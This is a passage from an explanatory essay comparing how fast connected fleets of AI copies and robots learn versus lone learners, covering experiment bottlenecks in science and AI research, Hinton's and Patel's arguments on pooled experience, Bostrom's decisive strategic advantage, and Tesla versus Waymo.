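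*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to comparing total experience on real robots. One, two, four or eight arms practiced picking up a bowl and putting it down elsewhere until they succeeded 80% of the time. According to the paper, the lone arm needed about as many episodes as each arm in the group of four. The times below assume that episodes took as long with fewer arms as they did with eight.

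| Arms | Episodes per arm | Total episodes | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 147 | about 147 | 57 minutes |
| 2 | 325 | 650 | 2 hours |
| 4 | 147 | 588 | 57 minutes |
| 8 | 64 | 512 | 25 minutes |

Two arms took about twice as long as one, and four were no faster than one. Eight arms were about 2.3 times as fast as one but used more than three times as many episodes in total. The proposed explanation is that a single arm always has the same background, while a group needs a policy that works with several. Among the groups, larger ones needed slightly fewer episodes in total. However, each success rate came from only ten trials, so a few lucky grasps could change these figures considerably.

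The lone arm was therefore the most sample-efficient, as in the SOP experiment, but it learned an easier skill. Its policy might be enough for a factory that needs one arm at one bench, but a company that wants to sell the skill to thousands of customers would have to train it in many more places, and the lone arm's early lead would matter much less.

Experiments in simulation can vary the number of robots while holding the total amount of data exactly constant. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues did this with simulated walking robots, keeping the number of policy updates and the amount of data per update the same. More robots shortened the training, but beyond a certain number the policy became much worse. With 98,304 steps per update, 4,096 robots contribute 24 steps each, but 16,384 robots contribute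 only six, which is too few to show what happens after a stumble. Using very few robots was not ideal either, because consecutive steps from one robot are very similar.

Phone-packing robots are far from that limit, because each completes whole episodes. The missing experiment for them would run 96 robots for one day, 16 robots for six days and one robot for 96 days, with the same number of new policies and the same storage for each group. It would then test each policy both where the robots had practised and on robots that had never practised. The single robot would need more than three months to produce one result.

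## Does the same limit hold for scientific experiments?

Scientists often face the same limit as the lone robot in the fleet comparison, which researchers couldn't speed up however clever they were, because an experiment is an action whose result they have to wait for. Successive rounds therefore set a minimum time for a research project, as they do for learning a skill, but the length of a round varies far more in science than in robotics. A study of ageing can take decades, while a computer can check a step of a proof in a fraction of a second.

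### Amodei's argument

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks how fast science would move with millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks several things would limit their progress, starting with the "speed of the outside world". Growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Many experiments also build on earlier ones. A large project, such as a cure for cancer, may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

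Amodei guesses that such a system could give biology the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. The last two would both be at least a hundredfold speedup, so he is claiming that there is a fixed delay before results arrive, not doubting the average speed.

Suppose a therapy needs four successive animal studies of six months each, followed by a one-year trial in people. A million copies of an AI system might develop 1,000 such therapies in parallel, but each would still take three years.

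Amodei expects a large speedup despite the delay because he thinks a shortage of good ideas has held biology back more than slow experiments have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes, even though no single experiment took that long. However, researchers spent part of that time sequencing the genomes that revealed what CRISPR does, which weakens the example.

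### Ways round the wait

*You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how people learn from experience, divides research output into three factors: how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. The slow pace of physical processes mainly limits the number of experiments.

A good choice of experiments can sometimes remove rounds altogether. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 tests. Testing a mixture of half the samples, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on takes ten tests, but each has to wait for the one before. There is a better way:

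1. Number the samples from 0 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits.
2. Make ten mixtures. The first contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on.
3. Test all ten mixtures at once. The pattern of positive and negative results spells out the number of the contaminated sample.

This takes ten tests and only one round, but it depends on knowing in advance that exactly one sample is contaminated. Scientists often don't know what kind of answer to expect, and then they can't plan every test beforehand.

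More effective treatments can also shorten trials. By a common rule of thumb, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16 / e² people in each, where e is the effect size in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,600 people per group, and one with an effect of 0.5 needs about 64. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. Smaller trials can recruit faster, but they don't shorten the wait for an effect that appears after five years.

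When an effect is slow, researchers need a faster proxy, such as cells in a dish instead of animals, or a blood test that predicts how a person will age. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, also recommends faster experiments and better measuring tools. Simulation is the fastest proxy when the simulator is accurate enough. But researchers have to check that a proxy predicts the real outcome. If the outcome takes ten years and no old records exist, the first check also takes ten years, but later studies can then use the proxy without waiting.

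Some readers of Amodei's essay doubt that the delays are fixed. One asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable, when AI systems could give them many times more thought than humanity has given any subject. Another suggested that humanlike robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster than human hands can.

The critics are right that Amodei shows only how long current methods take, not that faster ones are impossible. He largely accepts this, since he expects intelligence to find ways around many of the bottlenecks over time, so the disagreement is about how soon that will happen. The critics don't name a faster method for most of the delays, and any new method would first need to be tested against the slow one.

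### Six rounds in an automated laboratory

Automated laboratories allow a partial test of these arguments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein. They made the protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, robots mixed and measured the reactions, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

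In six months they tested 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plastic plates, each with 384 small wells. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The six main rounds used 480 of the plates:

| Round | Plates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 designed recipes with no earlier results to go on |
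| 2 | 32 | Reactions became cheaper, with similar yields |
| 3 | 64 | Costs fell and yields rose |
| 4 | 48 | Costs and yields both improved sharply |
| 5 | 62 | Both improved further |
| 6 | 128 | Yields jumped, while reaction costs stayed similar |

The number of recipes per round doesn't explain the pattern, because the sharp improvement came in round four, the second-smallest round. Before that round, the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the best published recipe. They had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. These changes came together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning.

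Extra plates could not have replaced the later rounds either. Twenty ingredients at five possible concentrations each give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, recipes. A plate held 78 of them, each repeated four times. The laboratory could try only a tiny fraction of the recipes, so it needed earlier results to decide which ones to test next.

But the chemistry accounted for little of the time the rounds took. The reactions usually ran for 20 hours, so the six rounds needed about five days of incubation in six months, if all the plates in a round incubated together. People spent some of the remaining time fixing inaccurate dispensing, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, and preparing better DNA and extract. The last three rounds took only two months, though they used almost as many plates as the first three. If every round had taken two days, all six would have taken 12 days. OpenAI's *GPT-5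 lowers protein synthesis cost* says that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration". These figures fit that claim, but most of the delay between iterations was avoidable.

The experiment also shows the risk of testing in a proxy. The small wells allowed thousands of tests, but reactions in larger tubes get more oxygen and produce more protein. Of the six top recipes that Smith, Wong and colleagues list, the one with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield in the small wells, so they might have discarded it if they had relied on the small-well results alone.

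This was an easy case for automation. The reactions finish in a day, a plate reader measures the result, and the broken-up cells don't have to grow. By contrast, six successive mouse studies of three months each would take 18 months, even with no gaps between them. The recipes also may not work equally well for other proteins. When the team tried one recipe on 12 other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine of them.

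### Mathematics and code

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* contrasts biology with fields such as mathematics, where computation alone can verify an idea. A proof can still have many steps that depend on one another, but the wait between them is short. A lone learner needed up to 500 days for the 50-step procedure at one trial a day, but would need at most just over eight minutes at one trial a second.

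Copies are also easy to use in mathematics, because many open problems don't depend on one another. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in 11, and the failures used only computing time. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the next day, much sooner than researchers could correct a failed animal study.

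Software can work in the same way. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. People had previously needed 20 person-years to verify the core of one operating system. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage, because the properties it proved were often narrower. And although a proof can rule out a certain kind of crash, developers still have to let customers use the program to learn whether they like it.

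### AI research waits for computers

AI research falls between biology and mathematics. Researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they can often find out whether an idea works only by training a model, which can take from minutes to months.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much an AI system learns from a given amount of this experimental computing. On each of eight tasks, the tested system designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system wrote and ran the code, so programming skill mattered less. In a sample task that they published but didn't use, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a messy collection ten times as large. Each attempt could run one experiment at a time on one graphics processor, with limits of 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time.

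They recruited 24 human experts and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert used all 40 processor-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* was 40 / 20 = 2. The multiplier measures sample efficiency, with processor-hours in place of robot-hours.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed roughly 17 hours to match 40 hours of expert work. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

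Better choice of experiments can therefore save a lot of waiting, as Amodei's critics would hope. But several other results in the study limit this conclusion:

- The models' final scores after the full 40 hours showed no such acceleration, and doubled only about every 15 months. Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but have improved more slowly at going beyond it.
- When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but real research seldom comes with a clear score.
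- None of the 540 model submissions that they classified contained a newly invented component. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this may reflect the tasks or the short budget as much as the models.

Thinking can partly replace experiments. When Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by 38%, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and decided what result would make it stop an experiment. A system that could predict results perfectly wouldn't need to run the experiments. On a test of such predictions, the best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of predicting that the last score will repeat and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

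TasteVal doesn't measure how well a model would use 1,000 processors. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra processors, like extra robots, allow more experiments in each round but don't replace further rounds. Extra processors can also shorten some rounds by splitting up a single training run, whereas extra robots can't make pouring one cup of tea any faster.

### Can AI researchers shorten their own rounds?

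Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own development without more hardware. The need for computing power to run experiments and the months it takes to train each new model could slow them down. The systems could run smaller experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They could also stop unpromising runs early, or use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

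The last option could break the usual floor. If the first run takes 60 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before, the total is

60 + 30 + 15 + … = 120 days

however many runs there are. If each run is only 10% shorter than the last, the total approaches 600 days. Such gains can't continue forever, but no comparable trick makes each generation of mice grow up twice as fast as the last.

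Researchers do not yet know whether small experiments are enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing with research labour. In their main model, the two are good substitutes. In a second model, which assumes that progress needs experiments at the scale of the largest systems, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing. Their data are too limited to decide between the two models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the role of computing for experiments to future research.

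How companies use their computers suggests that experiments are a serious constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. In July 2026, 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still regarded computing as the main bottleneck. He said the checks before one large training run now used as much computing as training a whole model had 18 months earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. AI agents were doing more of the work, but the company also had more computers, so the record doesn't show which mattered more.

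### What would a bigger budget change?

Suppose a project received ten times as much money and equipment. How much sooner it would finish depends on what its researchers are waiting for:

| Kind of work | Typical wait for a result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and well-specified code | Seconds to hours | Hardly any from the outside world; good ideas and computing matter more |
| AI experiments | Minutes to months | Mostly computing, so money and equipment; time for the largest training runs |
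| Cell-free protein synthesis | About a day | Equipment, materials and people's work between rounds |
| Animal studies | Months | Time, unless cells or simulations give reliable answers |
| Long-term effects in people | Years to decades | Time, unless early signs predict the outcome |

A field can move up this table. Finding a protein's shape used to require laboratory work that could take months or years, but AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, can often predict it in minutes. It can do this because it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories around the world had measured over several decades and shared in a database.

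## Do connected copies gain a decisive advantage over isolated learners?

A group of connected copies of an AI system learns faster than one copy working alone. This advantage is decisive only if rivals can't catch up, and the most serious rivals have copies of their own. Geoffrey Hinton argues that copies can pool experience so much faster than people can that machines may soon be much more intelligent than humans. People can also pool experience. AlphaFold, for example, was trained on data from decades of shared laboratory results.

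### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and precisely made chips, but exactly the same model can run on many of them. A brain's knowledge, by contrast, depends on the quirks of that one brain and dies with it. Thousands of identical digital copies can each look at different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from the data the others saw.

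People can't pool knowledge this way because one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. A student has to learn to mimic the teacher instead, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

Geoffrey Hinton has estimated that a spoken sentence carries a few hundred bits of information at most. Copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", according to a 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. If a sentence holds 300 bits and takes five seconds to say, speaking a trillion bits nonstop would take more than 500 years.

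This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the size of a message doesn't measure how much anyone learns from it. A short sentence such as "the notch faces up" could save a listener many failed attempts with a plug, because they already know what a notch is and how to turn a plug.

Hinton's main examples are chatbots, which he says can learn thousands of times more than any one person. According to Sorensen (2023), in *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he has said that neural networks "could also learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world". That remark was about learning from more kinds of information, not about copies, so applying his argument about copies to fleets of robots is an inference. It seems a fair one, because robots have even more to gain from sharing experience, since extra processors can speed up reading but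 not physical practice.

### Workers that merge what they learn

In his 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Dwarkesh Patel applies the same idea to jobs, arguing that AI systems are less useful than they look because they don't learn at work. An employee who has been at a company for six months knows its customers and has learned from many small mistakes, but the chatbots Patel describes lose most of what they learn when a conversation ends.

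If developers solve this problem, Patel expects copies to work throughout the economy and merge what they learn, so that one system in effect learns every job. Ten thousand copies that each worked for a year would give the merged system 10,000 years of work experience. He thinks merging what copies learn could quickly lead to something like a superintelligence, even if learning methods didn't improve further.

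Much of that experience would be useful only where a copy gained it. Knowing how one hospital files its records doesn't help at another, and the first may forbid the copy to share anything it learned there. A household robot would learn both where one family keeps its glasses and how to hold a wet glass, and only the second lesson is worth sending to the other robots. Averaging the copies' weights can also dilute a lesson that only one copy has learned. Patel's system would therefore need a way to separate general lessons from local ones, and permission to share the general ones.

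### What if each copy is a slow learner?

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, replied to Hinton in a 2023 blog post, *Mortal Komputation*. He objected that the argument leaves out how much each copy learns from its own experience. If a copy learns far less than a person does from each interaction, sharing among thousands of copies may only make up for the difference.

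A simple formula shows where the two sides break even. Let N be the number of copies and e the amount each learns per hour, as a fraction of what a person learns. If pooling works perfectly, then

learning speed compared with one person = N × e

For 10,000 copies this gives:

| What each copy learns per hour | Learning speed of the group |
|---|---|
| A thousandth of what a person learns | 10 times as fast as one person |
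| A ten-thousandth | As fast as one person |
| A hundred-thousandth | A tenth as fast as one person |

Copies never pool their experience perfectly. In the earlier batch-size example, 10,000 copies learned only 100 times as fast as one. If each copy had a thousandth of human efficiency, the group would learn a tenth as fast as a person, whereas perfect pooling would make it ten times as fast.

Hinton has a partial answer to Huszár's objection. In a Cambridge lecture, summarized in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, he argues that digital systems can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any procedure yet found for brain-like hardware. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error. But learning well in a very large network isn't the same as learning a lot from one hour of practice, so this doesn't settle the objection.

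Some rough estimates of e fall near the bottom of the table. By the age of 13, a child has typically heard or read fewer than 100 million words, while language models have trained on about 11 trillion, or 110,000 times as many. Driving gives a smaller ratio. The self-driving company Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, the year it opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix. That is about 13,000 times the 1,500 miles a person covers by practising for 50 hours at 30 miles an hour.

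Both figures make the machines look worse than they are. A language model knows about far more subjects than a 13-year-old does, and the learner driver already has years of other experience to draw on. In Huxiu's record of an industry panel, *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), Zheng Yujing, the technical head of a robot-data company, says that people learn to use a new machine within hours only because they have spent 20 or 30 years learning to see, speak, touch and move.

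An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours. Waymo's 20 million miles took about 670,000 hours at 30 miles an hour, so if all the learner's waking hours count, the ratio falls from 13,000 to about six. Six is too low, since most of those waking hours had little to do with driving and Waymo also practised in simulation. The true ratio could be almost anywhere in between, which makes it hard to say who is right.

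Newer systems have weakened Huszár's objection on narrow tasks. The robot arm that learned to insert a plug needed eight minutes of practice. A person might need one minute, which would make the arm about an eighth as efficient as a person, rather than a thousandth. In the TasteVal research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best human expert, which makes e greater than 1. But the plug always started in the same place, and the research tasks came with a clear score. Nobody has shown that a robot can learn its way around an unfamiliar kitchen as quickly as a new member of staff.

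The objection also applies only to how fast a skill is learned the first time. Suppose a person needs 100 hours to learn a skill and a robot needs 100,000 times as much practice. The fleet then needs 10 million robot-hours, which 10,000 robots would gather in about six weeks of nonstop practice. After that, any new robot can be given the skill by loading the weights, while each new person still needs 100 hours. Once more than 100,000 workers need the skill, training people takes more total practice than training the fleet. Slow learners can therefore still be worth copying if the skill is in wide demand.

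### Four rivals

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner "achieve complete world domination". A company whose robots no competitor can ever match would have a decisive advantage in business, but it would still fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

**One person.** Someone who lives to 80 is awake for about 467,000 hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots gathers that much experience in two days. If the robots learned a thousandth as efficiently as humans, the fleet would need just over five years to learn as much as the person did in a lifetime, again assuming perfect pooling. The fleet would eventually learn more than the person, at least in breadth. But this is weak evidence that a fleet could dominate the world, because no single person's knowledge prevents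 it from doing so.

An isolated copy and a connected group learn equally well from each hour of practice, so Huszár's objection doesn't apply here. In the earlier example, 100 robots learned a skill in ten hours and a lone robot took about six weeks. The lone robot catches up after those six weeks if that skill is all anyone needs, but it falls further behind every day if there are always more skills to learn.

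Connected copies have the largest advantage when a system must be shown to be safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One car would take about 1,250 years, so it could never provide this evidence, however well it drove.

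Humanity's eight billion people are awake for about 128 billion hours a day. A million robots working around the clock would gather 24 million hours of experience, about 5,000 times less. People pool their experience badly, since much of it gets lost as it passes through speech, books, schools and patents. But they don't all need the same knowledge. A surgeon can rely on the people who made the scalpel without learning how to make one.

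A fleet of robots would also depend on the people it was competing with. Robots now learn largely from recordings of people, and people build them, repair them and reset their workspaces between attempts. A fleet in conflict with everyone else would lose its supply of new recordings and spare parts. Bostrom's concern is with a system that becomes intelligent enough to overcome this dependence, which would take much more than a large store of practice.

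The hardest test of a fleet's advantage is another fleet, because both can copy and merge. Bostrom suggests comparing the leader's head start with the time the important advance takes. If a system goes from human level to far beyond it in a few days and the next project is six months behind, the leader gets there alone. If it takes many years, several projects probably get there at about the same time. In past technology races, the lead was usually between a few months and a few years. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, and the United States did not achieve world domination in those four years.

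By this comparison, embodied experience seems an unlikely route to a decisive strategic advantage, because a fleet can grow only as fast as factories build robots. A fleet that doubles every year needs about ten years to grow from 10,000 robots to 10 million. That leaves rivals plenty of time to respond, unless the shared policy improves suddenly for some other reason.

### Tesla and Waymo

Self-driving cars offer the best real test of whether the fleet with the most experience wins. Tesla has sold its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, to ordinary car owners, who have to watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. At the end of 2025 they compared as follows:

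| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | More than 8 million cars sold, only some of them using Full Self-Driving | About 2,500 taxis |
| Distance | About 7 billion miles with Full Self-Driving on and a person supervising | About 127 million miles with no driver, by September 2025 |
| Public taxi service | Small, with an employee in each car | Driverless in five US metropolitan areas |

Tesla had about 55 times as many miles as Waymo, but Waymo was clearly ahead in driving without a person. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides without an employee in the car. The 2026 essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* treats driving as a nearly ideal case for learning from data, because this one task is valuable enough to justify collecting examples endlessly. But it notes that Tesla's customer data alone didn't produce a working driverless taxi, and the company sent out taxis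 with people on board to collect corrections.

Waymo's and Tesla's safety records can't be compared directly. Waymo's own analysis of its 127 million miles found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes with Full Self-Driving on, but a person was supervising and may have prevented many crashes, so the figure measures the driver and the software together. Tesla's taxis had covered only about 250,000 miles by October 2025, far too few to measure how often they cause serious injuries. Waymo's total is less than half the distance that Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires.

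The two companies differ in more than distance driven. Waymo's cars have lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar as well as cameras, and they rely on detailed maps of a limited area. Tesla depends almost entirely on cameras and wants its software to work on nearly any road, which is a harder problem. Waymo started in 2009 as a Google project, years before Tesla sold its first driver-assistance system. Waymo's staff can also advise a taxi that gets stuck.

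Tesla and Waymo miles also provide different information. When a Tesla owner takes over just before a mistake, the recording resembles a correction in human-gated DAgger, and no robotics laboratory has nearly as many of these corrections. But owners also take over when they change their minds about where to go, and Tesla uploads only some of what its cars record. A Waymo taxi has to deal with its own mistakes, so each mile shows more about how the system behaves without help.

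This history shows that the fleet with more hours of experience doesn't always win, but it doesn't show that Tesla's data is of little use. Waymo's lead might come from its sensors, its maps or its smaller ambitions, and Tesla might have been further behind with fewer miles. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same car on different amounts of data.

### Why the next million hours may teach less

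In Huxiu's record of the panel, Peng Pai, who develops world models for the street-cleaning robot company 酷哇科技, gives an example of repetitive data. Driving 100 kilometres along a nearly empty road at noon may teach a model almost nothing. A single plastic bag at a market crossing in the morning rush can teach it more, because one kind of sensor may register the bag as an obstacle when another doesn't.

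Guo Junliang of 千寻智能, who works on pretraining robot models, told the same panel that once a company has enough recordings of one movement, further recordings add almost no value. He also doubted the commercial value of larger datasets if a robot still needs a lot of new data for every new factory. The panel did not settle on how many hours of data would be enough. Peng suggested that a company should stop collecting data in a given setting when an extra batch costs more to gather and process than it earns.

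*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that paid work is an especially poor source of new lessons. Its reasoning has three steps:

1. Customers need success rates of about 97% to 99.9%, so a robot must already be good at a job before anyone will pay for it.
2. The easiest way to become that reliable is to restrict the job, for example by always placing the parts in the same position.
3. A restricted job produces few failures, and what a robot learns from it hardly helps with the next job.

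The essay's example is a nut-inserting robot from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. At first, 1,000 insertions would have produced 98 failures to learn from, and by the end only 20. At a 99.9% success rate, there would be one.

Restricting the situations a robot faces is tempting because there are so many possible ones. The essay uses 18 quantities to describe the position of a two-armed robot on wheels, and six more for each object. If each quantity could take only ten values, a scene with one object would have 10²⁴ possible arrangements, and one with ten objects would have 10⁷⁸, close to the number of atoms in the known universe. No fleet could try more than a tiny fraction of them. These figures show why blind search fails, but they don't measure how much data a robot needs, because most of the arrangements don't matter and a network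 can often handle a position between two it has practised.

This argument weakens the case for fleets less than it seems to. Suppose a trained robot fails once in 10,000 jobs and does 100 jobs a day. A lone robot will see a failure about once every 100 days, while a fleet of 1,000 will see about ten a day. Each job teaches very little in either case, but only the fleet does enough jobs to learn from rare failures at a useful speed.

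The essay similarly concludes that large numbers of robots should together produce enough useful data, provided that their work is interesting and their owners can share the results. Homes are the most promising setting, since robots there constantly encounter new situations and a person can take control remotely when one gets stuck. Without such a setting, a company needs staff to invent new tasks for the robots. Its lead then depends on how well they choose those tasks as well as on the size of its fleet.

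### When does a lead keep growing?

Companies often describe a "flywheel", in which better robots attract more customers, whose data makes the robots better still. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright analysed this kind of competition in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). In their model, two firms improve their products with customer data, and the result depends on how much data each firm starts with, the shape of its learning curve, and whether one customer's data improves the product for others.

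The last distinction is between *across-user* and *within-user* learning. A robot that learns how to hold wet glasses can help all its maker's customers. If it learns where your glasses go, it helps only you, but it gives you a reason not to switch to another maker. Patel's merged workers depend on across-user learning, but within-user learning can protect a company even when its fleet is small.

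In a 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article, Hagiu and Wright contrasted smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat can learn a household's habits within days, so a new manufacturer soon has all the data it needs. Driver assistance keeps improving with more data because rare situations matter. Most robot jobs probably lie between these two, with rapid improvement at first and then a long period of slow gains in reliability.

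Suppose ten times as much data halves a robot's failure rate, and a leader has ten times as much data as its follower. The leader's robots then fail half as often. How fast each gathers more data depends on how many of its robots customers use.

- If halving the failure rate makes customers use ten times as many robots, the leader also gathers data ten times as fast. It stays exactly ten times ahead.
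- If customers use more than ten times as many robots, the leader pulls away.
- If they use only three times as many, the leader gathers data only three times as fast, and its relative lead shrinks. By the time the follower has as much data as the leader started with, the leader has only about 2.8 times as much.

The third case seems the most likely for most products, since halving how often a product breaks very rarely increases its sales tenfold. An important exception is an improvement that crosses a threshold. For example, making a car slightly better at driving itself saves its owner no wages until the car no longer needs a driver, at which point it saves the driver's entire wage. Demand might then rise far more than tenfold, and the first company to cross the threshold could increase its lead for a while. Once its rivals cross it too, further improvements matter less to customers and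 the gap can close.

### What rivals can copy, and what they can't

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's practice if it can get the trained weights. Hinton's argument also works against the leader here, because the property that lets copies share everything they learn lets a rival copy it too. A policy with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, which a fast internet connection can transfer in under three minutes. A thief, a departing employee or a decision to publish the weights could therefore end a lead that took thousands of robots years to build.

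Legal routes are slower but easier. A newcomer can buy recordings from companies that specialise in collecting them, download open collections such as Lightwheel's 100,000 hours of video, or practise in simulation. It can also learn from the leader's published research. None of these provides the leader's records of rare failures, which are probably the most valuable part of its data.

A leader's old data can also lose value when the leader changes its own robots. Peng lists reuse across different bodies as one of three tests of good robot data, because it determines whether a recording stays useful on a new robot. If a company replaces a simple gripper with a five-fingered hand, some of its old data no longer applies, and a newcomer that starts with the five-fingered hand has less to discard.

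Physical things are much harder to copy than weights. Stolen weights don't come with robots, repair workshops, trained operators, permits or customers who will let a machine into their homes. A company whose robots earn more than they cost can use the profit to build more, while a rival that only collects data has to keep raising money from investors. Members of the panel that Huxiu recorded said a key measure of whether robots pay for themselves is how many of them one remote supervisor can look after. A better policy raises that number, so it helps fund more robots by lowering costs as well as by increasing sales.

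A large fleet can also lose its lead suddenly, because copies share their faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles after some of them had driven past stopped school buses. It could correct the fault in every copy with a software update. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company recalled all 950 of its cars, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service.
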